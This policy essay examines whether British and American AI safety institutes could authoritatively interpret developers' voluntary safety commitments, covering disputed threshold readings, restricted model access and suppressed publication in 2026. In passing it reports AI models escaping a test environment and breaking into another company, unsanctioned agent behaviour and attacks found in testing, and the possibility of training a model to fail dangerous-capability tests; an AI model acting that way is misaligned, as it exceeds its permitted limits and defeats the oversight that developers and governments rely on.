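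The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system, escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, reportedly operating on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that a model that could do this clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports his question and a new dispute over whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. Johnston thought that on a "plain reading" they had. But he conceded that the framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and that the attack might not have included the most severe kind, which gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer the question about the threshold and promised a technical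 report after its review.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding good results) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. In February, OpenAI had promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. If it does, that will settle the row's meaning for later models, but the question of what the old version required of GPT-5.3-Codex may never be answered.

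### What a published reading could have settled

If CAISI had published its reading of the cybersecurity row in February 2026, it would have had to choose between at least three interpretations. It could have worked out the result of each from what OpenAI had already disclosed.

| When the framework requires misalignment safeguards | What decides the case | Result for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
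| Whenever a model is High in cybersecurity | OpenAI's own classification | Required |
| When it is High and the developer cannot rule out long-range autonomy | Whether OpenAI had a test good enough to rule it out | Probably required |
| When it is High and evidence shows long-range autonomy | Evidence from tests and use | Not required, on OpenAI's account |

All three results assume that OpenAI's internal use was "large-scale", which the card suggests but does not establish. Only the last reading clears OpenAI. The choice between the second and third readings matters because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluation for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. thezvi argued that a developer that cannot rule out a High level of autonomy must treat the model as having it.

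OpenAI had followed that rule for cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex met the High threshold, but treated the model as High because it could not rule this out. CAISI could have asked why the same doubt did not lead OpenAI to apply the rule to autonomy. OpenAI might have answered that it chose to be cautious about one threshold and never promised the same for every ability it tracks. It might have added that the second reading would require safeguards against any ability that nobody yet knows how to test. These are serious answers, but OpenAI would have had to give them in public, where buyers, journalists and the Attorney General could have judged them.

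CAISI's reading of the commitment could not have established whether the model had long-range autonomy. Someone would have had to define that ability precisely enough to test, and then run the tests. CAISI might have done both, but running the tests is measurement rather than interpretation. Its reading also could not have decided whether OpenAI had broken California law, which is a matter for the Attorney General and the courts, although a judge might have found the reasoning useful. CAISI had no way of knowing what OpenAI's drafters had in mind in April 2025, beyond what the company said later.

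The reading would also have mattered less within months. By July, the models that attacked Hugging Face seemed to have the autonomy that OpenAI's own interpretation required, so both sides' readings called for the safeguards. The remaining question was whether OpenAI had put them in place, and an outsider would have needed access to the company's internal systems to check.

### Why the institutes have said so little

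Eleven web searches on the three disputes and the texts behind them found no statement by AISI or CAISI that a developer had met or broken a commitment. None of the searches was specifically for such a statement, either on the institutes' websites or in the news, so one may exist. The closest statement found was AISI's remark in May 2024 about "real engagement".

The simplest explanation for the institutes' silence in all three disputes is that nobody gave them the job of interpreting the commitments. Rishi Sunak, whose government created AISI, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework", but his government did not ask AISI to do the marking. AISI has described its mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". The lack of a mandate doesn't fully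 account for the silence, because an institute can comment without a duty to do so, and AISI praised the companies' engagement in 2024.

Confidentiality explains fewer cases. Narayan attributed the government's refusal to discuss access to "commercial and security sensitivities". These could have kept AISI from naming companies after Bletchley or confirming when it received Gemini 2.5 Pro, though they became a weaker reason in the Gemini case once Google had disclosed the timing itself. They hardly apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, because the framework and OpenAI's account of its safeguards were both public, and an institute could have interpreted them without confidential information.

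The institutes may also think that the meaning of a promise isn't a scientific question. No experiment can show whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment. In an earlier case, according to Gallagher, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test, then released one that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model. More testing would not have settled whether it applied. But AISI interprets words whenever it decides what counts as unauthorised behaviour. Its scientists, or CAISI's, could also have studied whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work for long periods without direction. This explanation therefore accounts better for the institutes' silence about the meaning of the text than for their silence about the model's autonomy.

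Critics suspect that the institutes fear losing access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". There is no direct evidence that this fear kept either institute quiet in the three disputes, and AISI publishes findings that developers would rather not see. For example, it reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

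The lack of a mandate probably explains most of the silence, since it applies to every case and was reason enough for both institutes to stay out. But AISI's candour about models doesn't rule out fear, because a developer has more to lose from a finding about its promises than from one about its models. OpenAI could respond to AISI's jailbreak by improving its safeguards, and OpenAI itself published the result. If CAISI had concluded that the framework required safeguards OpenAI lacked, the California Attorney General could have cited that conclusion in a case against the company.

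## Access, publication and political direction in 2026

In September 2026 AISI lost early access to some new American models. The White House wanted US agencies to test them first, and the loss was apparently not a response to anything AISI had published. Three months earlier, Trump administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. An institute that wants others to accept its reading of a commitment needs facts about the model, freedom to publish its reasons, and enough independence for people to believe the reading is its own. AISI's main difficulty in 2026 was getting the facts, while CAISI had more trouble with publication and independence.

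### The interruption to AISI's access

Early in September, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic had announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to others, including foreign partners. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

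The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, soon asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the matter in the House of Commons. Burnham replied in general terms that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safer. In AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release "only last week". OpenAI's system card supports the claim about testing, since it includes AISI's findings. AISI therefore missed Anthropic's newest model at about the time it was testing OpenAI's most powerful one.

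On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, so the public evidence for the request comes from unnamed sources.

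The senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been US policy for every new frontier model. If so, either US agencies had finished testing Astra before AISI received it or OpenAI had departed from the policy. It is also unclear when the White House first made the request, so Anthropic may or may not have been responding to it when it withheld Mythos 5.1. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

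*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. AISI could presumably still use those models as any customer could, but it was too late to tell the developers about a problem before release. Customers also get a model with its safety filters on, whereas AISI often tests with some of them off.

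On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of the story, which added that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions. If the report is right, the reversal came 17 days after the request became public, and Britain had not passed a law or gone to court to obtain it.

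| When | Event | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before release | The Cabinet Office, and OpenAI in its system card |
| Early September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI | AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access, and Anthropic announced that only US organisations had the model |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request | Unnamed American and British officials, but neither company |
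| 11 October | The Telegraph reports the reversal | No one on the record in the first reports |

Permission to share models is also weaker evidence than a test. The Telegraph's story does not show that either company gave AISI an unreleased model afterwards.

Anthropic was free to refuse the White House's September request, but it had good reason to expect that refusing would hurt its business. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the company described the national security concerns as unspecified. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.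 The Pentagon had also effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February, after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

AISI's voluntary access depends on the goodwill of developers and of a foreign government that can pressure them. Under the Seoul commitments, AISI can take part as a "trusted actor" if a company or its home government accepts it. In September, the home government of the most important companies wanted AISI to wait.

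The interruption harmed AISI's ability to test models more than its ability to interpret commitments. AISI could still read Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks on their public websites. It also kept publishing, and on 28 September, four days after Politico's story, it announced its unflattering finding about Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. But it could not apply its interpretation of the commitments to Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic's partners began using the model, when doing so would have been most useful to the partners.

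### What CAISI can publish

The instruction to CAISI is known mainly from unnamed sources. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's latest executive order on AI. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says the halt covers reports on the capabilities of leading models. Neither Gizmodo nor Hsiao describes an order to stop testing.

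CAISI continued to publish some assessments. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model, is dated 8 July, and NIST released a summary on 17 July. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then about four months old. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI also came out in July. Both models are Chinese, which suggests that the restriction applied mainly to American models, or that officials were willing to approve reports showing that China was behind.

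GLM-5.2 would have been a good test case for interpreting a safety commitment. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu, promising to set thresholds for severe risks and keep its models below them. CAISI's main findings instead compare the model with American and Chinese rivals, from which readers can learn how far behind Z.ai is but very little about what it promised.

The halt seems to have outlasted its original justification. Officials reportedly described it as a pause while the government implemented the executive order, and the White House announced in early August that it had finalised the tests the order called for. But an Associated Press report of 8 November, carried by ABC News, still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, and said Congress first asked about the missing reports in August. The government may still have had other parts of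 the order to implement, or it may have come to prefer the new arrangement.

NIST has continued to issue written guidance. In late November it invited comments on CAISI's draft about measuring uplift, and it has also published practices for preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. At the beginning of December, CAISI could apparently publish general guidance on measuring uplift, but there was no sign that it could again publish a report applying that guidance to an American developer's model. A developer might still publish CAISI's results itself, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, before the halt, but the developer then writes the summary and decides what to leave out.

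Some pressure to lift the halt came from the president's own party. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and that American businesses had learned from them about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. These are arguments for publishing measurements, and Budd did not suggest that CAISI should say what American companies had promised. His request still matters for the interpretation of commitments, because buyers and courts cannot be persuaded by an interpretation that nobody outside the government sees.

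### A classified threshold and an unpublished framework

The order behind the halt is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs the Secretary of the Treasury and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that reaches their secret threshold for dangerous cyber capability becomes a "covered frontier model".

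According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government asks participating developers to give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they first release the model to "trusted partners", a group meant to include companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. CyberScoop reported that an earlier draft would have given agencies 90 days to test new models. Trump postponed signing that draft hours before the planned announcement.

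The NSA's director has unusual control over this process. He helps set the standard, makes the final decision on whether a model meets it, and decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch errors. In safety commitment terms, the director both interprets the threshold and verifies whether a model has crossed it. Courts also do both, but they publish their reasons, and higher courts can correct them.

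The testing framework built on the order is no easier to examine. A White House official announced on 3 August that the administration had finalised its voluntary cyber tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

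The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite that agreement. Nothing indicates that the White House has since released the text.

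The government has good reasons to keep the targets and exact tasks in such a framework secret. A list of test targets could show attackers which systems the government worries about, and a developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do well on them, or to fail them and avoid the label. These reasons apply much less to the definition of the threshold. OpenAI has published its definition of Critical cyber capability, and NIST's new testing platform describes its tasks and scoring while keeping its data hidden from developers. The government could similarly publish what a "covered" model can do and keep the targets classified.

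Without a published definition, outsiders cannot use the government's decisions to interpret a developer's terms. Suppose OpenAI rates a model Critical and the NSA decides that it is not covered. The NSA might have tested the model on better-defended systems and seen it fail. It might have accepted OpenAI's results but set a higher threshold, or it might have counted only attacks that the model completes without human help. Only the first explanation would cast doubt on OpenAI's measurement, since the other two concern the government's own definition. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model could not tell which explanation was true, so the NSA's decision would not help it judge what OpenAI's word "Critical" requires.

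The developers may learn more. Trump's team planned to discuss the tests with the companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House to talk about them. If the government explained its threshold to every developer, they could all adopt the same reading in private. This would achieve some of the coordination that McAdams describes, since each company might expect the others to follow the government's definition. But customers and insurers could not penalise a company for departing from a definition they had never seen, and a company that quietly interpreted it leniently would risk only the government's displeasure.

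### Who can direct the institutes

Ministers can direct AISI largely as they like. It has no statutory basis, it sits in the Prime Minister's office, and the minister responsible for AI safety, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet. That closeness could make AISI's staff reluctant to accuse a company of breaking a promise while ministers are trying to persuade the same company to invest in Britain. There is no public evidence that ministers have changed or suppressed a finding. AISI's announcement about Astra is some evidence of independence from developers, since OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed it.

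The British case that has caused most concern involves another public body, ARIA, which funds research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She objected that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain ARIA's chair. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it.

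ARIA does not run AISI, so Clifford's new job does not show that Anthropic can influence the institute. But Clifford was also the official who told MPs in 2023 what the companies had agreed to at Bletchley, in more detail than the published text. If asked today what that promise meant, he would answer as an employee of a company with an interest in the matter. An interpreter can avoid this problem by publishing its reading at the time instead of relying on officials' memories.

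CAISI is more exposed to political direction. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly as early as April. In October the administration reportedly planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

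The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director can affect what both AISI and CAISI see and what CAISI publishes. It asked developers to keep new models from AISI, and it declined to hand over the documents on the testing framework. Its head, Cairncross, was one of the two officials whom Lutnick reportedly invited to manage CAISI. When Budd wanted CAISI's reports made public, he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios rather than Lutnick, which suggests that by June he thought they could decide the matter.

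CAISI's official duties also make impartial interpretation awkward. When Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025, he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). NIST's page for the centre under its latest name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If CAISI concluded that "adequately mitigated" in the Seoul commitments requires more than American developers currently do, a European regulator could quote that conclusion against them, and CAISI would have helped to bring about the kind of foreign regulation it is supposed to prevent.

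CAISI's leadership has raised other doubts. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. A developer's former employee may understand safety frameworks better than almost anyone in government, but Anthropic's rivals could suspect him of reading its promises more generously than theirs. The Associated Press reported that the administration fired him within days. Mitchell described the change as a decision not to have Burns run the centre, and withdrew an earlier statement that he would leave it. Either way, CAISI had lost two directors by the end of July, which makes it hard to develop the consistent views that the *Skidmore* judges looked for.

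CAISI's limited funding adds to the dependence. The Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some observers therefore think moving closer to the White House could benefit the centre by bringing it more attention and perhaps more funding. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

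Critics have not shown that anyone altered a CAISI finding, but officials could mislead readers just by choosing which findings to publish. Suppose an institute studies 40 commitments and concludes that developers kept 20 and broke 20. If officials let it publish all 20 favourable conclusions but only five of the unfavourable ones, the public sees 25 accurate reports in which developers appear to keep 80% of their commitments, when the true figure is 50%. Readers could correct for this if they knew how the reports were selected, but in CAISI's case they know only that reports stopped appearing, except for a few on Chinese models.

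### Whether goodwill is a strong enough basis

The year's events suggest that an institute cannot be an authoritative interpreter if its access and ability to publish depend on goodwill. Anthropic and the White House kept a model from AISI without breaking any law, and officials suppressed much of CAISI's reporting, apparently without needing new legislation. A developer deciding whether to follow an institute's reading of a commitment has to consider whether the institute will still be able to publish in six months. Courts and insurers would be even less willing to rely on that reading. Doubts about goodwill also extended to the commitments themselves. Onwurah also asked Narayan in the letter whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

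The opposite conclusion is that testing survives because governments and developers both want it. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and it gave AISI its most powerful model in the same month that the White House asked for a delay. The White House official told Politico that US agencies should test American models first, not that AISI should never test them. The administration reportedly changed its mind without any statute compelling it to. Governments want early warning of dangerous capabilities, and developers get free expert testing and can tell customers that a government has examined their models.

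The second conclusion is convincing about testing, but a developer can want its models tested without wanting its promises interpreted. Suppose that a developer gains 2 units of benefit from each pre-release test, and loses 10 if the institute publishes a finding that it has read its own commitment too leniently. If the chance of such a finding is q per test, the developer gains from cooperating only while 10q is less than 2, which means q must be below one in five. An institute that criticised developers more often than that would lose its access, and one that knew this might hold back.

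Refusing to cooperate can also harm a developer. Anthropic's absence from AISI's testing led to newspaper stories and a question to the Prime Minister within days. If such attention does a developer 3 units of harm, it will keep cooperating until 10q reaches 5, so the institute can publish a critical reading after as many as half of its tests. The figures are invented, but the comparison suggests that publicity about who has refused testing protects an institute's independence. Britain weakens this protection by not commenting on which developers have given AISI their models. Secrecy in Washington also weakens it, because a developer that can blame its absence on an unpublished government policy has less to explain.

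On this evidence, mutual interest is probably enough to keep most tests going, with occasional gaps, but too weak to protect an institute that regularly tells developers they have misread their own promises. It also does not protect an institute from the government that employs its staff. AISI kept publishing when it lost access to models, whereas CAISI had most of the facts it needed but could not publish reports on American models. Being unable to publish is worse for an interpreter than losing early access, because an institute can still explain what a public commitment requires without early access, but cannot influence anyone outside the government if it has to keep its interpretation secret.

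Technology executives signed a new voluntary accord on 29 September, at the time of a White House summit (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept to the accord. Monitoring would require someone to decide what the accord's terms mean.

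## What would make an institute's readings authoritative

If AISI or CAISI published a reading of a developer's commitment, the developer could ignore it. Public bodies whose non-binding views have changed decisions usually had a clear job, gave public reasons and dealt with someone who could act on their views. The institutes would need more than that, because developers can rewrite their commitments and also supply the models that the institutes test.

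### Eight conditions

An institute needs a mandate to interpret commitments. Without one, a developer can answer an unwelcome reading by asking who requested it, and a buyer has little reason to prefer the institute's view to a law firm's. Neither institute has such a mandate. In October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) promised AISI "a significant role in shaping our collective understanding of technical standards". A technical standard could define a word like "uplift", but a role in writing standards is not a mandate to interpret what OpenAI or Anthropic has already committed to.

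Assured access to models matters less for reading a commitment than for knowing whether a reading will work in practice. For example, testers have learned that some thresholds have no fixed meaning until someone states a token budget. An interpreter who had never run the tests might not think of this. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before its release, as MPs warned in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

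After AISI's access was interrupted in September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to keep it. The effort included the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations in New York. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but access that takes this much diplomacy to keep is not assured. CAISI is in a stronger position because it has signed agreements and the White House wants American agencies to test first, though its agreements are voluntary too.

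People also need a procedure for putting questions to the institute. In the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, campaigners published their own letters and analyses because nobody had the job of answering their questions. A procedure would set out who may ask, which questions the institute accepts and how long it may take to answer. It would also protect the institute, since answering a hospital's question looks less like an attack on a developer than volunteering an opinion would. The deadline is important because the Dutch contact point took four years over the complaint about Uber, and safety frameworks have existed for little more than three. Neither institute appears to take such questions, though CAISI invites comments on its draft guidance.

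The institute has to publish its reasons for a reading, and a developer must not be able to edit them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces part of the transcript of a Commons hearing on 30 November, in which Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. An institute may have to leave out details of a model or its safeguards to protect a developer's legitimate secrets, but it should not let the developer remove the argument for a reading. AISI explains its tests in public but has not explained what any commitment means, while CAISI has apparently been unable to publish its reviews of leading American models since June.

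Consistent readings let buyers predict how the institute will interpret the next developer's promise, though consistency can only come with time. The institute may change its position, but it should say so and give the reason. The two institutes would also need to be consistent with each other. Neither has published a reading yet, so neither has a record to judge. Their joint model tests suggest that they could write joint opinions.

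An institute needs independence from both ministers and developers, because either may want a particular answer. AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November that capabilities might "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although it remained highly uncertain. Burnham read from the letter at the hearing the next day and promised to publish it. AISI was evidently willing to give him alarming advice, but Burnham, rather than AISI, decided to make the letter public, and he used it to introduce a policy of his own. An interpreter needs to be able to publish when the government would rather it didn't. CAISI is further from meeting this condition, since White House officials have reportedly controlled what it publishes.

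An institute's independence from developers depends partly on money. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion a year and AISI's funding at £80 million. That is more than £25,000 spent on AI for every £1 of AISI's funding. Staff of both institutes could earn far more at the companies whose commitments they would interpret, so the institutes would need rules on who may work on which developer's commitments.

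A duty to reply would require a developer to publicly accept an institute's reading, defend another one or amend its promise, so it couldn't wait for an awkward reading to be forgotten. No developer has this duty towards either institute. *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs, identifies the same weakness, noting that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". The American transport department has a duty to answer the NTSB's recommendations, but this doesn't clearly make it accept more of them, so the main benefit is that refusals become visible.

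Finally, someone other than the institute has to act on the reading, such as a purchasing department, an insurer or the California Attorney General. CAISI has closer ties to a buyer than AISI does because it works with the federal purchasing agency.

If an institute could have only two of the eight features, it should choose the mandate and the freedom to publish reasons. The UN Human Rights Committee has influenced courts even though it has no investigators of its own and cannot compel anyone to act, but a secret reading from a body with no mandate would give outsiders nothing to follow.

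### What the institutes could do without a statute

Most of the conditions can be met without legislation, at least in a basic form. British ministers created AISI with a policy paper, and an American commerce secretary gave CAISI its present role by announcement, so either government could add interpreting commitments to its institute's duties in the same way.

| Condition | Possible now | What a statute would add |
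|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Ministers or the Commerce Secretary add interpretation to the institute's role | A role that the next minister cannot remove |
| Access | Developers sign agreements with fixed notice periods | A right to test before release, with a penalty for refusal |
| Procedure | The institute publishes its rules and deadlines | Little |
| Published reasons | The institute promises to publish every opinion, and agreements limit redactions | A duty to publish that officials cannot waive |
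| Consistency | The institute keeps a public register and explains each change | Little |
| Independence | Staff declare interests and stay out of cases about former employers | A fixed term for the director and a protected budget |
| Duty to reply | Developers promise in their frameworks to answer within 90 days, and the institute lists those that do not | A duty that a court or regulator can enforce |
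| Others who act | Governments put readings into purchasing conditions | A legal defence for developers that follow a reading |

An institute needs a statute to secure a right of access that developers cannot refuse, an enforceable duty on developers to reply to its readings, and protection from ministers. Voluntary versions are still worth having. If Google DeepMind promised to answer any published reading within 90 days, failing to reply by then would break that promise, and no one would need to interpret the promise to see that.

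CAISI has less freedom than the table implies. It could write rules this month for taking questions, but the White House might not let it publish the answers. General guidance still seems possible, so CAISI could start by explaining a word that several American developers use, without applying it to any of their models.

### A model opinion on "significant uplift"

An opinion on a commitment could fit on two pages. The example below concerns the invented promise of extra safeguards for any model that gives novices "significant uplift" in a dangerous laboratory task. It uses the trial in which 30% of novices succeeded with the model and 18% with the internet alone. The estimate of ten attempts is also invented.

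| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | How large an effect on novices counts as "significant uplift"? |
| Text | "We will apply additional safeguards to any model that gives novices significant uplift in this task." The developer has not defined the phrase. The opinion covers this version only. |
| Readings considered | A rise of 20 percentage points in the success rate; a rise of 10 points; a rate 1.5 times as high; a statistically significant difference; success by at least half of the novices. |
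| Evidence | The developer has explained that it wants to limit how many more people can do the task. The institute estimates that ten novices will seriously attempt it over the next decade. The trial shows that the readings give different answers. |
| Reading chosen | A model gives significant uplift if it raises the success rate by at least 10 points over the internet without an AI model. The safeguards are due once the evidence makes a rise of that size more likely than not. |
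| Reasons | Percentage points count extra successes, which is what the developer wants to limit. With ten attempts, a 10-point rise means one extra success in a decade. The institute considers that a significant change for a task this dangerous. |
| Review date | Twelve months after publication, or sooner if the developer changes the clause or the estimate of attempts changes. |

The figure of 10 percentage points comes from a short calculation. The expected number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the rise in the success rate, so ten attempts and a rise of 10 points give one extra success. With twenty attempts, a rise of five points would also give one. A developer that thought 10 points too strict could therefore say which part of the calculation it disputed, and the institute would have to defend or revise its estimate. Some of the intelligence behind the estimate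 would be secret, but the institute could still publish the formula and a range for the number of attempts.

One step in the reasoning, deciding how large a change is significant, is not technical. Intelligence analysts can estimate how many people will attempt the task, but no experiment can show that the threshold should be one extra success in a decade. The Commons committee believes that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. It listed the absence of defined harms and risk thresholds as the first of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. An institute could avoid this decision by using a risk limit set by the developer or ministers. If neither has set one, it would have to choose a figure itself and say so.

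The level of certainty required of the developer is a separate choice, and it can change the result. On the trial alone, there is about a 63% chance that the true rise is at least 10 points, so the safeguards are due under the model opinion. They would also be due if the developer had to rule out a 10-point rise, because the trial is consistent with a rise of more than 20 points. But they would not be due if someone had to show with 95% confidence that the rise was at least 10 points.

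The opinion takes the middle course because the developer promised safeguards for a model that "gives" uplift, not for one that might. OpenAI has applied a stricter rule to itself, treating a model as High in cybersecurity when it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. An institute could recommend that rule to all developers, but claiming that this developer had already promised to follow it would add to the clause.

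The stricter rule would also make the outcome depend heavily on the size of the trial. Suppose a model gives no help at all, so that 18% of novices succeed with or without it. A trial with 100 novices in each group would rule out a 10-point rise, with 95% confidence, only about 58% of the time. The developer would need about 183 in each group to raise that to 80%. A developer with a harmless model might reasonably resent having to add safeguards because its trial was too small, though it could run a bigger one.

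Even with the model opinion, someone would still have to check that the trial was sound and that the safeguards were in place before deciding whether the developer has kept its promise. The developer's reply should appear beside the opinion, so that a reader who finds the argument for 10 points unconvincing can see the alternative.

### Who should interpret the commitments

In January 2025, the British government promised to consult shortly on binding regulations for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* notes that the government also intended to strengthen AISI's role by putting it on a statutory footing. If the government had enacted both measures, AISI would have had its own legal existence, and regulators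 or courts would have had to decide what the binding rules meant.

Ministers now defend a mixture of voluntary testing and diplomacy without ruling out a law. Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate common safeguards. His four principles for AI, which he set out at the November hearing, include independent experts who can check whether developers are managing risks effectively, perhaps from inside the companies. Such checks would be verification, and Burnham did not say who would decide what the experts should check against.

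On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the main argument against a British law. He thinks no country can legislate alone for the most advanced models, because they come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his warning that if a legal step deprived Britain of access to frontier models, "That would be counterproductive". This is a serious argument against requiring a test before a model is released in Britain, since a developer might launch elsewhere first or skip the British market. It is a weak argument against giving AISI a mandate to interpret developers' commitments or requiring developers to answer its readings, because neither would delay a product.

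The government may already be seeking some of the access that Reynolds is cautious about. In October, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government had tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. As Smith describes it, the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If it passes in that form, ministers will have a legal way to get the facts. AISI will benefit only if they use the power on its behalf, and inspecting a company does not settle what the company promised.

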